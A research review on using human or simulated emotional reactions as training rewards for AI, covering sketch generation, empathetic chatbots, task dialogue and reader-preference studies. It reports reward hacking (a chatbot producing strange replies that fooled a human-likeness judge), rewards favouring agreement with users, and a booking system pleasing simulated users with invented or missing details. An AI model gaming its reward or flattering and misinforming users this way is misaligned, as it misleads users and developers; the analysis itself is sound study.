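1. Do reactions carry information about quality, as judged by people other than those who reacted?
2. Whose reactions carry it? Tears from general readers might indicate little while those of trained readers indicate more, or the two groups might be responding to different merits.
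3. How much of that information does a reward model keep? It could learn that readers like well-prepared endings, or only that they like endings with a death.
4. Does the link between reaction and quality survive training on the reaction?
5. Does training favour manipulation? Even if quality holds up on average, a model might learn to flatter or alarm the readers who are easiest to affect.

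## Experiments that used a felt reaction as the reward

A few research teams have trained systems directly on how people seem to feel. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) trained a sketch-drawing program using the facial expressions of people who looked at its sketches. They believed they were the first to improve a generative model with spontaneous reactions rather than ratings or button presses. After training, they tested whether the new sketches prompted more positive expressions and whether people chose them over the old ones. The choices weren't part of the reward, so they give some evidence about whether the drawings themselves had improved.

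### Training a program to draw what makes people smile

The program, Sketch RNN, had learned from a large collection of human doodles. It represents each sketch as a list of 128 numbers and can turn such a list into pen strokes, so a random list produces a new sketch.

Jaques and colleagues first ran a pilot study to learn which expressions to reward. A webcam filmed seven people as they rated the quality of 30 sketches. An existing neural network estimated how strongly each face showed various expressions, and the researchers compared each reading with that person's own average, because resting faces differ. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58), which involves frowning, and sadness (−0.41). With only 30 sketches, the true correlation for contentment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

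Next, 28 people looked at 334 sketches in a web app that recorded their expressions. The researchers trained a predictor network, which served the same purpose as a reward model for text, to estimate people's facial responses from a sketch's 128 numbers. They then trained an adjuster network to change a random list of numbers so that the predictor forecast more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness. A gate inside the adjuster controlled how much of the original list changed.

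For the tests, the researchers generated hundreds of new sketches with the original and trained programs and showed them in random order to people at home, who didn't know which program had drawn each one. In the facial test, with 76 people and 536 sketches, every expression moved in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant, both only narrowly.

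The result was clearer when 79 people compared pairs of sketches. They chose the trained program's sketch 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.47. The researchers' statistical test overstates how certain the result is, because it treated every choice as independent even though each person made about 59 on average. Still, a small amount of facial feedback seems to have produced sketches that people liked better.

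### Better drawings or better triggers

Facial expressions were a noisy measure of the drawings' quality. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces, which the app showed them through the webcam. One person smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. The researchers also cite earlier work in which many people smiled when they were frustrated. People's faces also showed more sadness and less concentration as they saw more sketches, so the same drawing could earn a different reward depending on when it appeared.

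Some of this noise does little harm. If a person smiles at their own face throughout the session, subtracting their average expression removes much of the effect. Random smiles slow training but don't push the drawings in any particular direction. The problem is more serious when some feature of the drawing causes smiles without making the drawing better.

The cats may be an example. After training, the program drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. Whiskers and a clear face make a cat easier to recognise, which most people would call better drawing. But viewers may also smile back at a smiling cat, however well it is drawn. Choices between pairs of drawings can't separate these explanations, because people may prefer a friendly cat for the same reason they smile at it.

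The rhinoceros sketches are better evidence of improvement. The original program often drew rhinoceroses that looked like something else or like scribbles, and the trained program drew more realistic ones. A researcher could have measured this by asking other people to name the animal in each sketch. An artist could have judged the cat sketches while ignoring the cats' expressions. Without such tests, the experiment supports only the modest conclusion that training on smiles produced sketches that general viewers preferred.

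The experiment also optimised the program only lightly against the reward. The program trained on one batch of reactions, and the researchers collected no more as its drawings changed. Much longer training against the same predictor might have led to overoptimisation, with the program drawing wider and wider grins on the cats while the drawings got worse.

The choice of expressions also limits where the method can be used. Sadness was associated with low ratings for doodles, so the researchers trained the program to avoid evoking it. But Hanich and colleagues found that viewers liked film clips about death more when they felt sadder. Applying the sketching reward to the story about Kai would train the model to make readers less sad, which would probably make its story about grief worse. Image reward models trained on ordinary preferences can also have emotional biases.

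### What "verifiable" means for a simulated feeling

Filming an audience is slow, and a conversational model may need many thousands of reactions during training, so more recent work uses simulated users. In the RLVER experiment, Wang and colleagues used a simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, as the chatbot's reward.

Most of what determines that score is set before the conversation starts, when a language model writes a background story for the simulated user, including which kinds of reply should raise or lower the user's emotion. After each chatbot reply, the simulator judges whether the reply served the user's hidden intention and raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points.

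Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that scored 13.3 on this measure. After training in which it wrote private reasoning before each reply, it scored 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark in June 2025. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score hardly changed, and the gains didn't come simply from writing longer replies.

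The word "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In RLVER, a developer can read the simulator's reasoning to see why a reply scored badly, but this only confirms that the simulator followed its script.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a chatbot's score depends on the simulated user's script. They built a more demanding simulated user that revealed less about itself and gave positive feedback only to replies that addressed its hidden aim. The chatbot that had scored 79.2 scored 59.6 with this user. A stricter checker in mathematics wouldn't change which answers are correct, but neither of these scores can be treated as the right one unless someone establishes which simulated user responds more like real people.

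The standard simulated user could also respond well to general encouragement that didn't address that user's goal. During training, the chatbot praised users more and tried more often to identify deeper feelings, but it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift towards genuine empathy. The chatbot could equally have learned whatever this simulator rewards, and their results can't show which happened because they come from simulated users, language-model judges and standard benchmarks. They cite correlations with psychological measures, but these concern the simulator's scores and don't show whether the trained chatbot comforts anyone.

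### A judge that rewarded strange replies

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo-N1* that the simulator behind RLVER has a structural weakness because a single model both plays the user and gives the score. In their own simulated conversations for evaluation, they withheld the scoring criteria from the model playing the user.

Zhang and colleagues trained their companion chatbot, Echo-N1, with an empathy reward based on a language model's judgement rather than a simulated feeling. The model reads the conversation, infers what the user needs at that moment and decides whether the chatbot's reply is better than a reference answer. A better reply earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. The researchers inferred needs instead of asking people because people often misjudge what they need. Someone may say they like enthusiastic replies, for instance, but want calm, practical advice in a stressful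 week. The researchers also thought that annotators would drift towards their own preferences. These are fair criticisms of self-report, but without it the developer has less to check the inference against. To partly address this, the researchers had the dialogues' original annotators check the analyses and graded replies used to build the judging model's training data.

They also added a reward for sounding human, using leading language models to judge whether each reply came from a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies that the models mistook for human ones. The researchers call this a severe case of reward hacking. It shows that a capable language model can be a poor judge of a human quality, and that a rising reward may hide this. It doesn't show that rewards based on feeling fail in the same way, because the models were judging human-likeness.

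Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training with a judge that saw replies without the preceding conversation produced text that had a human style but didn't make sense as an answer. They therefore added examples that included the conversation, and others in which they swapped the user's last message for one from a different dialogue. They report that training with the resulting judges stayed stable and made the chatbot more empathetic and natural. They also argue that reward models that give only a single number are especially easy to exploit, but the failure they describe came from prompted language models, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

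### When feeling better is the aim

Emotional rewards are easier to defend for comforting conversation than for sketches or fiction. A person who turns to a friend or a chatbot after a bad day usually wants to feel better, so improving their mood is part of the goal, as laughter is for a joke. Someone who asks for a story about grief wants it to move them, and may be glad if it leaves them sadder.

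Accuracy matters even in a comforting conversation, but RLVER's reward favours giving simulated users what they want, whether or not the facts support it. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. A chatbot that gently pointed out the user's share of the blame would probably earn a low score, even if it was right. In another 57 scenarios, the user wants sincere praise for something they did. The reward doesn't always favour agreement, though, because in 132 scenarios the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of the problem.

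*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of this problem by giving a simulated user two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and the other for the relationship with the chatbot. A chatbot that calms someone down but loses their trust therefore does poorly on the relationship score. In the benchmark's 2,222 scenarios, the chatbot may have to comfort someone, build rapport, repair trust after its own mistake or keep a boundary under pressure.

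Each scenario also defines a realistic good outcome. Suppose a user's negative emotion starts at 80 and the good outcome is 50. A chatbot that brings it down to 65 earns half of the emotion part of the final score, and one that brings it down to 50 or lower earns all of it. When a chatbot has to refuse a request, Zhu and colleagues expect the user to end up less frustrated but not happy about the refusal.

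A final score doesn't show which replies helped, so the researchers also credit each reply. A reply earns half of any fall in negative emotion plus half of any improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. If negative emotion falls by 10 points and the relationship improves by 4, the reply earns 0.07. The researchers then subtract the conversation's average credit from each reply's credit. If three replies earn 0.07, 0.01 and −0.02, the average is 0.02, and the adjusted credits are 0.05, −0.01 and −0.04. These add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the reward for the whole conversation.

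This method raised a small model, Qwen3-8B, from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 0 means the user ended as they began and 100 means the good outcome on both scores. Without credit for individual turns, the model reached only −4.9. The gain was also large with a simulated user built on a different language model, from −23.7 to +16.6, so the chatbot had learned more than the habits of one simulator. But its scores for comforting and rapport were noticeably lower with this second simulator, perhaps because the two simulators differ in what they treat as warm.

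Keeping a boundary was the hardest task. All 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the simulated user worse off, and the trained small model only broke even, at +0.2. The final score depends only on the user's emotion and the relationship, so a chatbot gets no separate credit for keeping the boundary.

Zhu and colleagues compared their simulators with people. Annotators talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better, producing more than 4,000 judgements. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's, where 1 would mean identical order. The simulators are better at spotting weak models than at ordering good ones. Two small models came last on every list, and leaving them out lowers the correlations to about 0.71 and 0.52.

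Two Gemini models ranked in the middle or just above it with the simulators but came first and second with people. Sampled conversations suggested that annotators liked how these models sided with the user, for example by proposing to work the problem out together. The annotators were playing a role and judging how well a model handled it, so their ratings didn't measure whether someone who was actually upset felt better. The comparison covered only the 15 existing models, so it didn't test whether people preferred the chatbots trained on EIBench.

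### When feeling better stands in for something else

Train booking is a useful test of an emotional reward because a researcher can check separately whether the system booked the right ticket. The user mainly wants that ticket, and a pleasant exchange, though welcome, can't make up for the wrong departure time.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested this reward on a system that finds and books trains, hotels and restaurants. At each turn, the system drafts six possible replies. A simulated user reacts to each, and the researchers score a positive emotion as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. To get a reply's "emotion advantage", they subtract the average of the six scores from its score and divide by the standard deviation. If two replies get 1, three get 0 and one gets −1, the average is 0.17 and the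 standard deviation about 0.69. The advantage is then about 1.2 for a positive reaction, −0.2 for a neutral one and −1.7 for a negative one.

The researchers compare replies at the same point in the same conversation. A user whose preferred hotel is full may be unhappy with every reply, but the system can still learn which one left the user least unhappy. If all six replies get the same reaction, the researchers discard them.

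Using a version of Meta's Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they compared this reward with one for completing the task. The starting system had already learned from human dialogues labelled with emotions. In 3,000 simulated conversations per system, Feng and colleagues found:

| Reward added to the starting system | Tasks completed | Average user sentiment (−1 to 1) | Missing or invented details |
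|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Emotion and task success | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on emotion alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system could please the simulated user with false or incomplete information. Adding the reward for task success eliminated the drop in task completion, but also most of the gain in sentiment.

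The result didn't fully repeat with another model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Training it on emotion alone raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%, although missing and invented details became more common with this model too. So an emotional reward doesn't always reduce task success. Whether it does may depend on how a particular model earns the reward, which a developer would find hard to predict without measuring task success.

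The simulated user was also only roughly accurate at predicting human emotions. Its macro F1 score was 52.1%, where 100% would mean no missed or false identifications in any category. The people Feng and colleagues paid online to use the systems typed much shorter requests than the simulated user did.

Those people rated how they felt afterwards at 4.22 out of 5 for the system trained on both rewards, compared with 4.05 for the version without emotion training. 91% of them thought the system trained on both rewards had completed the task, compared with 88% for the other version. Each system received fewer than 100 ratings, and the researchers report statistically significant improvements only over an older emotional system, not over the version without emotion training. They didn't ask people to try the system trained on emotion alone, so it isn't known whether real travellers would have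 been as pleased with it as the simulated ones were when it gave them the wrong train.

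## How reactions differ by reader, occasion and label

Two people can react differently to the same story, and one person can react differently on a second reading or after learning that a model wrote it. Developers who train on readers' reactions treat them as evidence about the text, so if 60 of 100 readers cry at a story, the developers need to know who those readers were and whether they would cry again.

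### Two groups judge the same prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained readers with general readers. The judges were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated people from an online research platform. The same writers and three AI models from 2024 wrote the excerpts, which were up to 450 words long and in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. Writers and models had the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the scene.

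Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt of the same scene, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written excerpt in one task and the one closer to the author's style in another. Nobody judged their own writing. The readers made 10,920 judgements in total.

When the models worked from the instructions alone, trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, with an odds ratio for AI of 0.13, while general readers preferred the AI ones, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

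The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If readers pick the AI excerpt 58% of the time, its odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is the AI excerpt's odds divided by the human excerpt's, or about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a lower ratio means readers preferred the human excerpt. These ratios make preferences look stronger than the percentages do. A ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, and 1.82 means that general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

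The groups also differed in how far their members agreed with each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if readers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On writing quality, it was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. If general readers choose the AI text 57% of the time, two of them will agree on about 51% of pairs by chance, because 0.57² + 0.43² is 0.51. A kappa of 0.08 means they actually agree on only about 55%. Two trained readers would agree on 61% of pairs by chance and actually agree on about 77%.

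### What an average of general readers contains

One general reader's choice is therefore a very poor predictor of the next reader's. If a developer collected only one choice per pair, most of the data would reflect individual taste or inattention. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because tastes vary. They screened out people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which makes inattention a less likely explanation.

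Averaging over more people helps. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k readers, meaning how well it would correlate with the average of a fresh group of the same size:

reliability = kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

In this part of the study, 19 general readers and three trained readers judged each pair. The formula puts the repeatability of the group's verdict at 0.62 for the general readers and 0.68 for the trained ones, so it takes about 19 general readers to match three trained readers. The formula treats kappa as the correlation between two single readers, which is only approximately right.

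However, a repeatable verdict isn't necessarily a good one. Averaging readers' reactions preserves their shared tastes and cancels opposing ones. Suppose half of the general readers love long, winding sentences and half hate them. The average reward for such sentences will be close to zero, although almost nobody is indifferent to them. If most readers also slightly prefer text that is easier to follow, that small shared preference will determine much of the reward. A model trained on it would learn to write clearly, which is useful, but not that half its readers love long sentences.

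### The reversal after training on books

Chakrabarty and colleagues next bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. This is called fine-tuning. Both groups now preferred the AI excerpts, as their choices on writing quality show:

| Readers | AI method | Odds ratio for AI | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Instructions only | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
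| General | Instructions only | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The trained readers' new preference was modest, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.16 to 3.02. But they agreed with each other more than before, so they weren't guessing between two excerpts they could no longer tell apart.

Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits that trained readers disliked. Before fine-tuning, these readers were less likely to choose an excerpt if a detection program rated it as machine-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't mark down such excerpts. After fine-tuning, the program flagged 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%, and clichés no longer explained the trained readers' choices. This fits the worry that a reward based on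 general readers' preferences would not penalize stock phrases. But it also shows that trained readers disliked AI prose partly because of particular faults, which a developer can remove.

The reversal is based on only 30 AI excerpts, one from each fine-tuned model. The researchers compared each with three human excerpts. The excerpts were also too short to test how a longer story produces its effects. An excerpt of 450 words has little room for the kind of preparation that makes the renewed library book moving.

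*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62.2% after it. This is probably not independent confirmation of the earlier paper, because the expert data appear to be the same. Both papers have 28 writers, 50 authors, 150 pairs before fine-tuning and 90 after it, the same ethics approval number and the same kappas for trained readers.

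The percentages differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which magnifies a preference. If three people each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. The paper's 131 lay judges gave the AI text the majority in 56% of cases before fine-tuning and 68.9% after. That is similar to the result for the 516 general readers. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

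### What each group rewards

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also compared the explanations that judges had to give for their choices. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for very long sentences. Lay judges called passages "moving" or "powerful" but seldom identified what made them so.

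Trained readers quoted particular lines and discussed how the narrator's perspective shaped the meaning more often than general readers did. They praised passages that earned their tone and objected to those that explained too much. Their comments therefore include some of the reasons for a response, which a record of tears alone does not. Some of the difference may be due to pay and practice. Trained readers had taught writing and received $75 for ten comparisons of quality, while the general readers in the 2025 study earned about $15 an hour.

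Marco and colleagues found a similar division between non-experts and experts without reading anyone's explanations. They calculated 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader would rate higher. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most to these predictions. The groups largely matched readers' expertise, although the grouping used no information about it.

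In one dataset, business students, most of whom were classed as non-experts, slightly preferred film synopses by a small AI model to those by ordinary human writers. The AI synopses had longer sentences and more varied vocabulary but scored as easier to read on a standard formula. These readers seem to have liked elaborate prose as long as it was easy to read.

The human stories that the mainly expert group favoured were less positive in tone overall and varied more between positive and negative. Their neighbouring sentences were also less closely related in meaning, which may have appealed to experts because it made the narrative less predictable. Rewarding cheerful, smoothly connected prose would push a model away from these traits.

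Business students favoured AI texts in 57.6% of comparisons, and literature students in another dataset did so in 23%. Critics comparing GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron favoured AI in 13%, and experts comparing AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker* did so in 2%. Expertise probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because each dataset also had stronger human writing than the one before. Even a general reader might have chosen AI less often in the later ones.

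None of these studies measured emotional response. Chakrabarty's readers chose the better written excerpt but weren't asked how either one made them feel. Marco and colleagues scored the sentiment of a story's words, and they list emotional resonance among the qualities that are hard to measure. A trained reader might therefore cry as a general reader does when the golden-haired child dies on Christmas Eve, but still judge the story badly written. If so, the two groups would differ in how much they treat their tears as evidence of quality, and a developer would gain very little by recording experts' tears.

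### Poems that readers found moving

An earlier study of poetry came closer to measuring emotion. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared ChatGPT's imitations with poems by famous writers, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Non-expert readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They also found them more moving, according to the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*

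Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts understood the AI poems more easily because they were simpler, and mistook the complexity of the human poems for AI-generated incoherence. That ease would then have raised the AI poems' ratings, as it seems to have done for the lay judges of prose. A reader who can't follow a poem by T. S. Eliot is unlikely to be moved by it, but that partly reflects the reader's experience with poetry.

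The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). His verdict is compatible with the readers' ratings, because people can enjoy banal verse. The ratings show that the AI poems were good only if non-experts' enjoyment is a measure of merit, and more ratings from non-experts can't settle whether it is. The poems are now mainly of historical interest, since they came from much weaker models than today's.

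### Meeting a work again

Annotators usually react to a text they have just read for the first time. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure often makes people like something more, which they call the mere exposure effect. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, describe how the psychologist James Cutting tested this with Impressionist paintings in 2003. He briefly showed psychology students both famous and lesser-known paintings, showing the lesser-known ones four times as often. Afterwards, these students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the pictures in class. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a good deal about which works enter the artistic canon.

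The students' preferences changed even though the paintings stayed the same, which would count against treating liking as a sign of quality. A developer could raise a style's score just by showing annotators more of it.

Meskin and colleagues suspected that the effect of exposure depends on how good the work is. They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure, but this didn't happen with Millais's. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, went further in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, from the University of Leeds, saying that people liked Millais's paintings more.

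If this holds for fiction, first reactions overrate sentimental work, and a second reading would help correct them. Readers might at first cry equally at both stories about the dying child, but a month later find the one with the snow and the golden hair tiresome and still be moved by the one with the library book. A developer could test this cheaply by asking the same people to read both stories again.

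The evidence so far is thin. The experiment compared only two painters, who differ in many ways besides quality, and it measured how much people liked the paintings rather than how moved they were. Critics' opinions also determined which painter counted as bad.

When Meskin and colleagues looked for bad paintings to use in follow-up experiments, they considered Armen Eloyan's work. They dropped him because they came to like his pictures more over time, and they reasoned that people should like bad art less with exposure. Researchers who choose bad art this way can't use it to test whether exposure makes people like bad art less, because they have already removed the cases that might have shown otherwise.

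### Knowing who made it

Readers in most of these studies didn't know which texts came from a model. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story does know, and this can change their response to the same words.

Porter and Machery tested this with another 696 people, who rated poems on 14 qualities, including emotion. They told some that a human had written the poems and others that AI had, and gave a third group no information. According to Nature Asia, people who believed that AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who believed that a human had. The label lowered ratings whether the poems were actually by AI or by celebrated poets. But as with Hanich and colleagues' film clips, calling a work moving is partly praise, so these ratings don't isolate what readers felt.

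*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) has more direct evidence about feelings. Participants read stories meant to inform civic decisions. The researchers then told most of them that AI had generated the stories and asked how this changed their feelings. Many felt the stories were less genuine, although some still thought the perspectives in them were valid. A control group read lightly edited excerpts from real people, and learning that these were not AI-generated often increased their trust. However, asking people how the news changes their feelings invites them to report a change, and the result conflicts with the small and inconsistent label effects in *Know Your Author*.

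Learning the source of a text can also change how people see a judgement they have already made about it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their trained writers after revealing which excerpts AI had written. One described being "pretty horrified". Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over more unusual writing, which suggests that ease of reading influences trained readers too.

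If an AI-authorship label lowers the scores of both outputs in a comparison by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and the label doesn't affect training. But the label may lower the score more for a text that depends on the reader believing that somebody means it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, readers often regarded the use of AI in emotionally important writing as a breach of social expectations.

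Suppose a model writes Mila two condolence letters after Kai's death. The first describes how much the writer misses Kai, and the second is plain and practical. Readers who don't know who wrote the letters might give the first a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. If Mila knows that a model wrote both, the first might lose 1.5 points because no person behind the letter misses Kai, while the second loses only 0.2. She would then prefer the second letter, by 0.8 to 0.5, but a reward based on blind comparisons would train the model to write the first.

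### Choosing an AI and feeling understood

Beliefs about the source can also alter reactions to conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which it was and gave them five minutes to exchange messages. The analysis included 944 people across two experiments, one with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and the other with Claude Opus 4.6.

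People who had chosen the AI rated it as more empathic than a human partner, by 0.72 points on average. Those who had wanted a human didn't rate the AI significantly higher. Shi and colleagues then used a language model to rate the empathy in the AI's replies and found essentially no difference between the two groups. Similar replies therefore seem to have produced different feelings, although a language model may miss differences that people would notice.

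The act of choosing may not have made the AI feel more empathic, because the researchers randomised only the partner, and people who chose the AI already thought better of it. Before the conversation, they considered it much less judgemental than a human, whereas people who chose a human expected far more emotional support from one. Either way, a chatbot's average empathy score depends partly on who decides to use it. If people who dislike talking to AI stop doing so, the score can rise even if the replies don't improve.

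The conversations also changed whom people wanted to talk to. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift towards AI occurred even among people who had first asked for a human. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. Daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Some of the preferences that developers record in future will therefore result from the chatbots people are using now.

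## What reward models learn from recorded preferences

A reward model learns from which texts readers chose, not from their emotional reactions. Researchers test it on pairs it didn't see in training, checking whether it gives the higher score to the text people preferred. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. A model can do better than that without having learned anything about feeling, for example by scoring longer texts higher if people happened to prefer them.

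### Choosing between two competent texts

People often choose one answer because the other contains a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests how well reward models predict preferences without that clue. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry and fiction to advertising. The researchers tried to match the texts in each pair for grammar, factual accuracy and length.

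Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious errors or for ignoring the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work good enough to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

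Four standard reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7%. Reward models can reach 95% on tests where the rejected answers contain factual errors or safety violations, so the researchers conclude that training mainly teaches them to detect errors. If so, a reward model could penalise a story for getting Kai's name wrong but couldn't detect whether his death was moving.

The average needs caution, though, because one of the four models reached 62.6% in English, which is far too high to be luck with 1,200 pairs. Nvidia designed another for mathematics, so its poor results on fiction are unsurprising. That model's English results are also identical to those of a much larger general model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

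The researchers contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But the higher figure comes from a single model on the English pairs:

| Reasoning reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

These six results average about 65%, so the advantage over standard models is about 12 points, not 29. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because all three models reason and the smallest two, which are the same size, differ by 25 points in English. Fourteen general-purpose language models that were also asked to pick the better text averaged 53.9%, and those with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

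Results varied widely by genre, but the most extreme ones come from very few pairs. One standard model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%. Almost every Chinese poetry score is a multiple of one eleventh, so the genre probably had 11 pairs, and these two models got 2 and 9 of them right. A coin toss would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, and the researchers report more than 100 genre scores.

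Fiction is a better test because it covers about 15 of the 51 writing categories. In English fiction, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.6%, while the other six reward models scored between 33.9% and 62.9%. The model that scored 33.9% did worse than guessing, usually giving the higher score to the story the annotators thought less creative.

The matching for length was also loose. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that favours long texts could therefore gain some accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* counts emotional resonance as part of creative quality, along with originality and style, but the annotators gave one overall score, so even a model that agrees with them 82% of the time may not be responding to the emotion in a text.

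### What an upvote records

Fein and colleagues had better results with LitBench, which uses upvotes on Reddit stories as labels. After training on 43,827 pairs, their best reward models chose the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. The best language model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%. Making a trained model reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning explains the high score on WritingPreferenceBench.

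Reward models also learn the distortions in recorded preferences. Fein and colleagues trained a small model on about a million pairs without correcting for length. Its accuracy stopped rising at 70%, and it gave the longer story the higher score in most cases. Another version, trained on 395,000 pairs without correcting for when stories appeared, stopped at 65%. Having many more examples didn't make up for either problem.

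Even after filtering, upvotes reflect more than a story's quality. People may upvote a story because it's funny, because they know the author or because they want to encourage a stranger. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Voters also don't have to read both stories in a pair, so a difference in votes may reflect different audiences as well as different texts.

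To find out what the votes reward, the researchers trained a small network to describe the differences between paired stories with 32 features. A language model put each feature into words, and a simple formula then used the features to predict the winner. This formula was right for 61.2% of pairs it hadn't seen. A positive weight means that stories with more of the feature tended to win:

| Feature of the story | Weight |
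|---|---|
| Protagonist's inner thoughts and emotional self-reflection | +0.178 |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 |
| Warm family relationships | +0.107 |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 |
| Abrupt shift from despair to hope | −0.073 |
| Sustained first-person focus on the narrator | −0.288 |

Some emotional content therefore affects which story wins. Warm families improve a story's chances and vivid suffering slightly reduces them, as one would expect if voters wanted to feel good. But a sudden turn to hope also reduces them, and the largest positive weight is for reflection, which may be sad. The descriptions are only a language model's interpretation, and two are hard to reconcile, since inner thoughts help a story while a first-person focus on the narrator hurts it.

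In one example from the dataset, the prompt was "Make me cry in two sentences," and voters chose the sadder story. In the winning story, a bereaved man hopes to wake and find his loved one alive, then thinks he will see her again only if he never wakes up. In the losing story, a first love comes back. A single pair can't establish a pattern, but people who want to cry evidently don't always vote for the happier ending.

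The researchers also tested their reward model on new machine-written stories, the kind it would score if used for training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people recruited online compared the reward model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring one 56.4% of the time, which is a weak result given that they were comparing the top and bottom of 64 stories.

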